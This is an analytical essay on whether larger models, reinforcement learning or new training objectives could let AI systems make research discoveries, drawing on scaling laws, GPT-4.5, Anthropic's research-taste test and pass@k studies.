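Demski also had a theoretical reason for optimism. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use that to answer questions about it. So prediction alone can lead a model to a conclusion that nobody wrote down in its training data, although the experimenters here already knew the answer.

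One participant on the forum made a related argument, that training on hard problems would produce good questions as a by-product. A model might practise on open problems in mathematics while a program checks its proofs. It would fail at most of them until it learned to try simpler cases and related problems first. Many of those smaller problems would also be new, so the model would have learned to pose novel questions without being rewarded for it. If this is right, premise 2 matters much less than it seems to, because rewarding answers to hard problems would also teach models to ask good questions.

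Another participant replied that an ability doesn't appear just because it would be useful. Telepathy would help animals a great deal in their social lives, but evolution hasn't produced it. Training can find an ability only if some setting of the model's parameters produces it. The comparison is slightly unfair, since human brains do pose good questions and no brain is telepathic, but the fact that brains can pose good questions doesn't show that a transformer can.

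If only a full proof earns the reward, a model that solves a special case and then runs out of time gets nothing for it. A model could therefore learn to work through smaller problems only if doing so sometimes led to the full proof within a single attempt. Developers could reward the smaller results directly, but then they would need a way to tell a useful special case from a trivial one. The two participants also disagreed about whether models could already solve new problems once a person had posed the question and laid the groundwork. The optimist held that they could, while the sceptic thought this was true only when the groundwork contained most of the answer.

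### How good is the list of past cases?

Anthropic applied the third premise in June 2026 when it suggested that models may yet acquire research taste. As examples of skills that models once lacked, it listed explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles. This is consistent with its admission that present methods may not be enough, since Anthropic has noticed a pattern but doesn't know whether it will continue.

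Jokes and riddles are poor examples for the training argument, though, because Anthropic doesn't claim that anyone trained its models to explain jokes. If the ability appeared as models grew, that supports the claim about size.

Software provides better examples. On SWE-bench, where models must fix real bugs and a program runs the tests, scores rose from a few per cent to nearly the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, where models must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% to nearly the maximum in fifteen months. These scores may overstate the models' abilities. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) warns that a high score sometimes means only that the model had seen the test questions in training. But the practical improvement in coding is too large for this to be the main explanation.

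The unevenness of progress is perhaps the best evidence for premise 1. In 2023 Amodei expected AI's abilities to improve together. When he returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast three years later, he said that overall progress had gone roughly as he expected, but that he would not have predicted code improving faster than everything else. Code is easy to check automatically, so developers can reward models for correct code on a huge scale. But code is also what AI companies most want to sell and what their own staff know best, so the reward may not fully explain its lead.

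One of METR's findings does not fit the training explanation well. If an exact score that is easy to compute were enough, AI should by now have sped up progress on well-known optimisation contests, such as training a small network to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time. METR found no clear acceleration in these contests, but it did find acceleration in the search for security flaws and probably in mathematics. It calls this a puzzle and suggests several possible causes, including how much people spend on running models in each field and how much the companies keep secret.

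Lists of the abilities that models have gained are also prone to selection bias, because they tend to leave out the ones that developers tried and failed to train. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a developer who had worked on coding for Google's PaLM 2 model describes a more careful way to track progress, which is to have each generation of models rebuild the same short research program. The program evolves 3D shapes to match a word. Early models needed paragraphs of instructions, while newer ones need only a link to the original paper. The newer models still had trouble setting up one component, debugging, and judging the shapes by eye, and the developer expected all of these failures to disappear within a year. The forecast doesn't cover a fourth weakness, that no model had come up with a simple, neat idea like the one behind that paper.

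The developer seems right to treat that weakness separately. When a model fixes a bug or reproduces a published result, there is something to check the answer against. There is no such check for which question deserves the next six months of work, so the past cases are weakest as evidence about choosing questions, the part of research where agents do worst.

### Greenblatt's objection

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues against expecting a sudden jump in ability, even if the argument is sound and companies start building much better training tasks. These tasks, called "environments", are what models practice on in reinforcement learning, and each has its own tools and scoring program. Optimists had told him that early environments were crude, and that abilities would leap ahead once companies had good ones.

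Greenblatt replies that companies have been improving their environments all along, so the trend already includes the benefit. He thinks steady progress is the sum of many advances, each of which felt enormous to the people who made it, and that progress would slow without more of them. He counts perhaps two breakthroughs in twenty years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale, beginning with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, and possibly large-scale pretraining, beginning with GPT-1. That is about one a decade, though he would accept a rate of one every seven years or one every twenty.

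He does think environments matter. He estimates that letting a model practise on one hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000 in computing, so it is reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task. A billion dollars would pay for a million environments at $1,000 each. If models can soon build good environments for themselves, he expects this to help gradually, because they will be useful assistants long before they can do the work alone. He would expect a jump if companies had so far got little from good environments and these turned out to be a much better use of money than the alternatives, but he saw no public evidence of that.

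One reply is that models did improve enormously in the areas where companies trained them hardest. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its best Claude model could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that this rose to about an hour and a half a year later and about twelve hours a year after that. Greenblatt can accept this, since he predicted fast progress and denied only that it would suddenly speed up. The increase was in fact smaller in the second year, about 8-fold compared with about 22-fold in the first.

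In the first of those years, reasoning models such as o1 arrived, which came from a new kind of training. In the second, companies mostly expanded the training they already had. Three models are far too few to prove anything, but we would expect this pattern if a new training objective brings a burst of progress and more environments of the same kind keep it going. Greenblatt grants that reasoning models probably pushed progress somewhat above the trend.

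A reward for discovery would be a new objective, so his point that the trend already includes the benefit applies less directly. By his base rate, though, most new ideas that excite people inside AI companies turn out to be ordinary contributions to steady progress, and a reward for discovery may be another. If so, the training claim could be true and the gap could still take several years to close.

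### What would count against it

Greenblatt's title makes fun of a habit that could undermine the training argument. Whenever a new round of training disappoints, the argument's defenders can say that the reward was wrong, the run too short or the model too small, and that the proper attempt is still to come. If they can explain away every possible failure like this, we can't use the argument to predict what will happen.

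Wyeth did better on this point. When discussing his claim, he agreed that a model would pass his test if it proved an open conjecture that nobody had invented for the test. According to METR, in 2026 AI helped settle three problems from famous lists, so anyone who still holds that models can't contribute to new research has to account for these results.

The training argument also needs a test that could count against it. Developers could start with a model that occasionally produces an acceptable research result, so that training has successes to reinforce. They would train one copy with a reward for discovery and a second copy, using the same amount of computing, on ordinary maths and coding tasks. Both copies would then get the same scaffold and the same unpublished questions from fields that neither had practised on. If the first copy earned increasing reward during training but did no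 better than the second on the new questions, that would count against premise 1 as applied to discovery. The same result at several model sizes would also count against the combined claim. If the reward never rose, the experiment would show much less, because the model might have had no successes to learn from.

A single failure shouldn't change anyone's mind completely, but repeated failures should have an effect. Suppose someone is 70% confident that training for discovery can work. They think a serious attempt has a 40% chance of showing a clear gain if they are right and a 5% chance of appearing to show one if they are wrong. After *n* failed attempts their confidence should be

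0.7 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.95ⁿ).

This is about 60% after one failure, 37% after three and 19% after five. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which overstates the evidence from repeated failures, since five companies using the same bad reward have really made one attempt. But it does show that people who argue the right training hasn't been tried have to say beforehand how likely a serious attempt is to work. If they always put that chance near zero, they can't also claim that training is about to close the gap.

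The argument could also fail if models succeeded without being trained for discovery. A larger model with no new reward might begin to choose good questions, or Gwern's loop might produce discoveries from a current model. Premise 2 would still be true, but missing training would not have been what held the models back.

People who blame a fundamental limit can also protect their view from evidence by deciding after each new result that it wasn't really creative. One member complained in Demski's discussion that any example can be argued against. People who hold this view should also name in advance the result that would change their minds.

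## How much does a bigger model help?

The claim that bigger models would help has the longest record of success. For most of the past decade, developers who made their models bigger got better models, and they could predict part of the improvement before training the larger model.

### Why bigger became the default

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. For example, the program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how strong players think. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where built-in knowledge helped at first but later held progress back.

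Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about search and learning, the two methods he thought could keep improving as computing power grew, though people often cite it in favour of bigger language models. He ended by asking for systems that can discover as we can, rather than systems that contain what we have discovered. People can cite that to argue for a new training objective as easily as for a larger model, and Sutton has since doubted that imitating human text leads to discovery.

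Scaling laws gave companies something more precise to act on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computing increase. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- *L* is the average error per piece of text, the quantity that pretraining reduces.
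- *E* is the part of the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated it at 1.69.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in the training data.
- *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results: 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28.

Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for those values. With ten times as many parameters and the same data, the middle term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, to 0.038, and the total falls to about 1.89. On average, the larger model assigns the correct next piece of text a probability about 5% higher.

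That is a small improvement for a tenfold increase, because the formula's data term hasn't changed and now makes up most of the reducible error. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow together. Chinchilla used the same training compute as an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, but beat it because it was trained on far more text.

The scaling law appealed to companies because they could train some small models, fit a curve to the results, and forecast the error of a huge one. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Most research ideas come with no such forecast, so a company with a billion dollars had a good reason to spend it on a bigger model.

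### Why lower error doesn't forecast discoveries

The formula predicts only *L*, which is an average over text that includes recipes and football reports as well as physics. The same small drop in *L* could come from predicting everything slightly better or a few difficult passages much better.

Even if we knew that the model had improved at scientific reasoning, we would still have to work out how much that helps it finish projects. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of its projects, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. So an improvement of less than one percentage point per step could more than double the number of projects the model finishes. But if the model always fails at one step, such as noticing that its approach isn't working, it finishes no projects,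 however much it improves at the other 99.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including what they got wrong. A perfect predictor of physics papers from 1900 would have produced many papers about the ether, the substance that physicists then thought carried light. The model might still have learned how to reason its way out of such a mistake, since some of the people it learned from did reason their way out of mistakes. But we can't tell from a low prediction error whether it will use that reasoning when nobody has yet written down the answer.

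### GPT-4.5 and the smaller model that followed

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is about the closest thing we have to a public test of model size. OpenAI described it as its largest model and a step up in pretraining, without the long reinforcement learning on maths and code that had produced o1. It didn't publish a parameter count. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and needed more computing power than a single cluster could supply.

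Outsiders have inferred the model's size, and Lockwood uses its price as a clue. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which he compares with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. A model that costs ten to fifteen times as much to use is probably much larger, although the price also depends on how much profit the company wants.

In OpenAI's own launch figures, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, while the smaller GPT-4o solved 9%. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason, solved 87%. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 63% correctly, GPT-4o 38%, and o3-mini only 15%. Size seems to have mainly added knowledge, with some skill, while reinforcement learning added skill at a much lower cost. If Amodei was right that a discovery needs both, neither GPT-4.5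 nor o3-mini was well equipped to make one.

Coding skill mattered more commercially. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster". This is his guess, but OpenAI withdrew the model from its service for developers less than five months after releasing it.

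None of this shows that the scaling law failed. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with the trend in Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released eight text-only models in that family within eight months of 2024, so its methods probably changed little between them. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which makes them a rough natural experiment on size. tmychow estimated how their benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute and extended the trend to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

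This is a fair defence of pretraining, but I would have expected GPT-4.5 to beat the trend. The trend is for fixed methods, and OpenAI had two more years to improve its methods after GPT-4. If those improvements helped, size may have contributed less than tmychow's comparison suggests.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. This too is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the compute used for either model. Epoch AI is uncertain about the exact numbers but thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less.

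Reinforcement learning gives a company a reason to train a smaller model. It requires a huge number of attempts, and if each attempt costs ten times as much, the same budget pays for a tenth as many. A smaller model can therefore learn more on the same budget, as long as it succeeds often enough to learn at all. Epoch AI expected the shift to smaller models to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute again.

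The LessWrong post *how to update if pre training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 each used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. After adjusting for the two models' more efficient design and the length of their training, the post puts GPT-4.5's effective advantage at 70 to 140 times. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, was still far better at contest mathematics. So for problems with a known answer, a change in training made up for a roughly hundredfold difference in pretraining. We don't know whether it would do the same for research, because nobody tested GPT-4.5 by giving it a week to work on an unpublished research question.

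### Claude Mythos Preview

People who think larger models still help can point to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that reached a 52-fold speedup in the company's code test. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed software tasks of about 12 hours. METR could put Mythos Preview only at "at least" 16 hours, because it had run out of long enough tasks. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

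Anthropic has not published parameter counts or training compute for Mythos Preview or the Opus models before it. It is reasonable to guess that Mythos Preview is larger, but nobody outside the company can say how much larger, or what else changed. Mythos Preview is a much better model than GPT-4.5, but it is a worse test of the effect of size, because we know roughly what OpenAI changed for GPT-4.5.

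### Can a model pick a better next step?

Anthropic has also tried to measure something closer to research taste. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In each session it found a moment when the researcher followed a direction that led away from the answer before the work got back on track, which gave 129 moments in total.

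Anthropic then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

These percentages are easy to misread because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and a bad choice isn't very hard to beat. As a check on the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour whatever a Claude model writes, but also that the models seldom improve on a researcher's good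 choices.

The two results together give a rough idea of how far the models have to go. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. Mythos Preview would then make the better suggestion in 0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*) of all cases. This is more than half only when *f* is above about 0.68, which means that more than two in three of the researcher's decisions are detours. The calculation is crude because many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, but it suggests that in early 2026 a good researcher's judgement was still well ahead of the model's.

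No model could be expected to win every comparison, so Anthropic set a practical ceiling by scoring an "ideal" next step written by a model that had seen the whole session. A model without that hindsight will probably never reach the ceiling. The room for improvement is therefore smaller than the 36 points between 64% and a perfect score.

The improvement from 51% to 64% may be real, but it is not much larger than chance could produce. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. Anthropic's chart also puts Opus 4.6 at about 55% and Opus 4.7 at about 59%, so the scores rise in steps of four or five points. If a great increase in size made Mythos Preview stronger, we might have expected a bigger step there than between the Opus models. We don't see one, although steps this small are within the margin of error.

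Like the code test, this test compares successive products that may differ in both size and training, so it can't show what caused the rise, however many moments Anthropic adds. Anthropic could find out more easily than anyone else by giving the same 129 moments to models that differ only in size.

Even then, the test would cover only part of research taste, because a person had already chosen each problem and the model had to suggest one step. The agents in the shadow evaluations made many sensible single steps, but failed because they committed to a poor direction for days.

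### Small models that differ only in size and shape

Academic researchers can't train frontier models, but they can train small ones and control everything about them. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) did this to study combinatorial creativity, which means combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

The experiment uses an artificial map in place of ideas. The map has 17,576 points, named AAA to ZZZ, and 52,728 links, each labelled with one of 26 letters. For each question, the model must find a route between two given points. The question may also require the route to use certain labels and avoid others. The models first learn every link, then train on many routes of up to ten links. The test uses pairs of points that never occurred together in training, so a model has to combine links it has learned into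 a new route.

The researchers score each route for utility and novelty. Utility depends on whether the route is valid and respects the required and forbidden labels, which stand in for practical demands on a research plan. A forbidden label is like a ban on experiments that cost too much, and a required label is like a requirement to compare properly with older methods. They score novelty on a scale, whereas an earlier test of this kind checked only whether the answer was in the training data. The creativity score is the average of utility multiplied by novelty, so a novel route that breaks the rules scores little or nothing.

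Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters, all with the same objective. At each size they varied the depth (the number of layers that process the text in turn) and the width (how many numbers represent each piece of text).

Models of about the same size can differ a good deal in creativity depending on their shape. Among the 100-million-parameter models, those with about 8 layers did best, while those with 2 to 4 layers or with 12 or more were much less creative. At all three sizes, the best width was 200 to 300 times the number of layers. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a shallow model can't make enough mental leaps in sequence, and that a narrow one can't represent enough different ideas at once. The comparison is a little rough because they kept depth times width roughly constant, which in this kind of network gives the wider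 models somewhat more parameters.

The kinds of mistakes changed with model size. The smaller models' mistakes were mostly invented points or links. At 100 million parameters, these inventions became much rarer, and routes that broke the logic of the task became almost as common as inventions. The larger model's failures were harder to spot, a problem that readers of AI agents' research papers may also have encountered.

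Size didn't help with the trade-off between novelty and utility. At all three sizes, the routes became less novel as the number of required and forbidden labels went up. Schapiro and colleagues think this trade-off might explain why reviewers found language models' research ideas more novel than people's but less feasible.

The first version of the paper's abstract concluded that the persistence of the trade-off casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of present language models. A revision removed that claim and pointed out that frontier models have billions of parameters. I think the revision is right. Tests over a hundredfold range of sizes, ending at 100 million parameters, tell us little about models thousands of times larger, and a random map has none of the structure that makes real analogies useful.

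The trade-off may also have little to do with language models. Lav Varshney, one of the coauthors, had earlier proved that any system that creates by combining ideas faces a limit of this kind. The more demands an idea has to meet, the fewer ideas meet them, and this applies to human researchers too. A larger model would still help if it got more novelty for a given amount of utility, but in this experiment it didn't seem to.

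### Creativity tests on full-sized models

Tests on commercial models show the same trade-off. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that when language models suggested new uses for everyday objects, the more original answers tended to be less useful (correlation −0.49). When a model's parameters were altered to make its answers more novel, their usefulness fell. A combined score for originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15%, but a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

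Other tests suggest that general ability, which tends to grow with model size, helps with some kinds of creativity more than others. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares models' scores on several creativity tests with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. The correlation is 0.61 for Kombine, which asks for analogies and blends of unrelated things, but only 0.18 for LiveIdeaBench, which asks for a research idea based on a scientific keyword. Squared, these correspond to about 37% and 3% of the variation in scores. QwQ-32B-preview, a model with 32 billion parameters, beat much larger models on originality.

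*CreativeBench* (2026) finds a similar split within one test, between combining known ideas and exploring for solutions outside the usual patterns. Scaling helped with combination but did little for exploration, and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, did slightly worse at exploring. *CreativeBench* attributes this to larger models having learned the usual solutions more firmly, which makes them less likely to try others. If that's correct, it counts against the size claim, because the shadow-evaluation agents also failed to abandon the approach they were taking. But the evidence comes from comparing commercial models, which differ in more than size.

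None of these scores should carry much weight. A later version of Schapiro and colleagues' paper replaces the artificial map with Kombine and tests 35 language models and 75 people. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 36.0 out of 100, while Kimi K2, with about a trillion, scored 20.9. Kimi K2 uses only around 30 billion of its parameters at a time, however. Anthropic's models got worse, from 52.0 for Opus 4.6 to 37.6 for Opus 5. So parameter count is a poor guide to the score. But the people scored 13.7, below every model. If people are still better at research, the test must not measure what makes them better.

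### Would another hundredfold increase change everything?

Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the age of scaling as a co-creator of AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that this age was ending. He thought a model a hundred times larger would certainly be different, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. His two main reasons were that the supply of text for pretraining is finite and that models generalise far worse than people do, so they need many more examples and still fail in odd ways. He expects the next big advances to come from new research ideas. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company betting on such ideas, so he has an interest in this view, just as Anthropic has in the opposite one.

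The Chinchilla formula helps show how much his first reason matters. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times data, so a hundredfold increase could mean ten times as much of each. Starting from Chinchilla, this would cut the removable part of the error by half, from 0.247 to 0.124. If there were no more data and the whole increase went into parameters, the removable part would fall only to 0.181, or by about a quarter. The formula may not hold so far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and developers now also train on text written by models. But if data ran out, making models bigger would clearly help less for the same compute.

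One reply is that nobody has tried a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute lately. According to *notes and updates on gpt 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compute grew about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The hundredfold increase took OpenAI from a model that wrote plausible paragraphs to one that could pass professional exams. Another increase of that size would take two tenfold steps, and GPT-4.5 was only the first, so it is too early to judge the full increase by that model.

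I think a better reply is that Sutskever's question is about increasing size alone, which companies no longer do. Halving the removable error might barely improve the answers that people see directly, yet produce the occasional good research result that reinforcement learning needs. Reinforcement learning could then make such results more common. On this view, GPT-4.5 was a disappointment because OpenAI sold it as a finished product, when a larger model is mainly valuable as a starting point for further training.

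This reply depends on whether a bigger model raises the rate of occasional success at research, and the evidence for that is thin. In mathematics with known answers, GPT-4.5 solved four times as many contest problems as GPT-4o before any long training in reasoning, which is the kind of head start the reply requires. For choosing questions and abandoning bad approaches, the only evidence is the rise in scores on Anthropic's next-step test, and the causes of that rise are unknown. OpenAI could have learned a good deal by giving GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning as its smaller models and comparing them on research tasks, but it hasn't published any such comparison.

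## Does a different training objective create new abilities?

If a larger model is mainly useful as a starting point for further training, a lot depends on what that training can add. It might give the model new abilities, or it might only make the model do reliably what it already did occasionally. Either would help. A model whose research ideas worked one time in a thousand would be far more useful if training made them work one time in two. But if training can only improve reliability, a reward for discovery will only bring out ideas that the base model already produces occasionally, so the base model has to be good enough to produce them.

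### Toy tasks that need a plan

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence that the objective matters. It uses four small tasks that stand in for creative work. In two of them, a model must find new connections in a network of facts it has memorised, as people do in wordplay or analogies. In the other two, it must construct new patterns that obey a rule, as people do when they design puzzles. A program scores each model by the share of its outputs that follow the rules, differ from one another and don't appear in the training data.

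In the simplest task, the network consists of parents with several children each, and the model has to name two children and then the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever makes up the joke has to think of the punchline first, even though it comes last.

Training a model to predict the next piece of text does little to teach it to plan like this. Both children come before the parent in the text, so the model only has to look up what they have in common to predict the parent. That shortcut is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, nothing in the training pushes it to choose a parent first. It then has to learn, pair by pair, which second child can follow which first child. With 100 parents and 100 children each, there are 10,000 links between parents and children but almost a million ordered pairs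 of siblings, so the model needs far more data than one that plans ahead.

Nagarajan and colleagues tried two objectives that remove the shortcut. In "teacherless" training, the model must predict the whole answer at once without seeing any part of it. Adding this to the ordinary objective raised the score of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, almost fivefold on the two network tasks. They also trained a diffusion model, which starts with a blank sequence and fills in all the positions over several passes. It scored up to five times as high as an ordinary model of similar size (about 90 million parameters). The ordinary models failed mostly because they repeated their training examples.

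So the objective can change how original a model is, even when the data stay the same. But the ordinary objective could also produce this originality, only less efficiently, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the difference to shrink as the amount of data grows. Teacherless training did little or nothing for the small transformers, so in this case the better objective seems to have needed a bigger model. The novelty is also modest, because every correct answer is another example of a pattern the model has seen many times. On news summaries, teacherless training made the larger models' output only slightly more varied.

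The researchers also found an odd way to vary a model's answers: they put a string of random characters before every training example, then gave the trained model new random strings. Its answers differed widely even when it always chose the most probable next piece of text. They don't know why this works. It could matter for discovery, because making many attempts adds little if they all try the same thing.

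### Learning from a group of attempts

Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which is how developers would most likely train a model for discovery. GRPO, a widely used version, compares attempts at the same problem in groups. Each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, from which the method works out its "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

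Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the task from that group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on the problems from which the model has most to learn.

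At one chance of success in 10,000, as in the earlier example, more than 99% of groups of 64 attempts teach the model nothing.

One exception is the method in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which gives each failure a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the group's average. When every attempt in a group fails, training therefore pushes the model away from what it tried. This doesn't show the model what would work, but it could help an agent that keeps returning to a bad approach, as long as the agent has a better one to fall back on.

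### Reliability and range

To tell whether training has added an ability, researchers let a model try each problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. At *k* = 1 it measures how reliable the model is, and at large *k* it measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

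Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it can solve at all. For example, a base model might be able to solve 90% of the problems in a test, each with a probability of only 0.05 per attempt, and never solve the rest. After training, it might solve 60% of the problems with a probability of 0.6 per attempt, and never solve the other 40%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
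|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 36% |
| 10 | 36% | 60% |
| 22 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 89% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model overtakes it at 22 attempts and is better for someone who can check a hundred answers. Searching for a discovery is often more like checking many answers, because one success is enough. Some newer objectives therefore reward the best attempt in a group.

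Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions were ahead at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. They found the same pattern on code and on problems with pictures. When they trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

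Because a wrong argument can end in the right number, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one test. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, at least one attempt was properly reasoned. They also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning of the current kind draws on reasoning already in the base model. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every *k*.

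This is discouraging for discovery but doesn't rule it out. Training that raised the success rate from one in 500 attempts to one in two would save a great deal of money, but it would find nothing that 500 attempts with the base model wouldn't. But if a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,024 attempts will record the problem as unsolved about nine times in ten. Yue and colleagues' test can therefore show that a model's range has shrunk on moderately difficult problems, but it provides little evidence about the very rare successes that discovery would depend on.

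### Was the training too short, or too long?

Later in 2025, a team at NVIDIA reported a more hopeful result with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), finding that longer, carefully controlled training does extend the range of problems a model can solve. *BroRL* (2025), a follow-up, started from the point where ProRL's progress had levelled off, after 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem. Continuing in the same way raised the coding score by 0.74 points, while switching to 512 attempts per problem raised it by 1.48 points, for a similar total number of attempts. These gains are small, and even with more attempts per problem, a success with a one in 10,000 chance still takes about 10,000 attempts. That is practical for a maths problem but hardly for a project that takes an agent days.

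Chen and colleagues think the usual training spends too long on problems the model can already solve. Once a model has solved a problem in one of eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More practice on that problem can't widen the range of problems the model can solve, but it makes the model's answers more alike, so the model loses solutions to other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the problems, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

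They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell despite the gains. Some of these changes must be luck, because a model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts more than a third of the time. A second experiment gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using the penalty for failures, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

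The full method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME contest from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The contest has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to a gain of three problems and a loss of two, which is too few to rely on. On the other three tests, the full method roughly matched the base model and GRPO did worse.

Other work supports the idea that ordinary training narrows a model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a trained model began its answers to AIME problems in 3.2 different ways per 16 attempts, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training, and the combination solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did.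 Reinforcement learning had apparently changed a few decisions that mattered and many other things that didn't help. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the network's internals. It finds that training changes the model's answers but not the internal signs of arithmetic mistakes.

Changing a few decisions could still be valuable in research. The agent that ruled out all internal signals within fourteen hours needed to make one decision differently, and it already had the skills to carry out the alternative.

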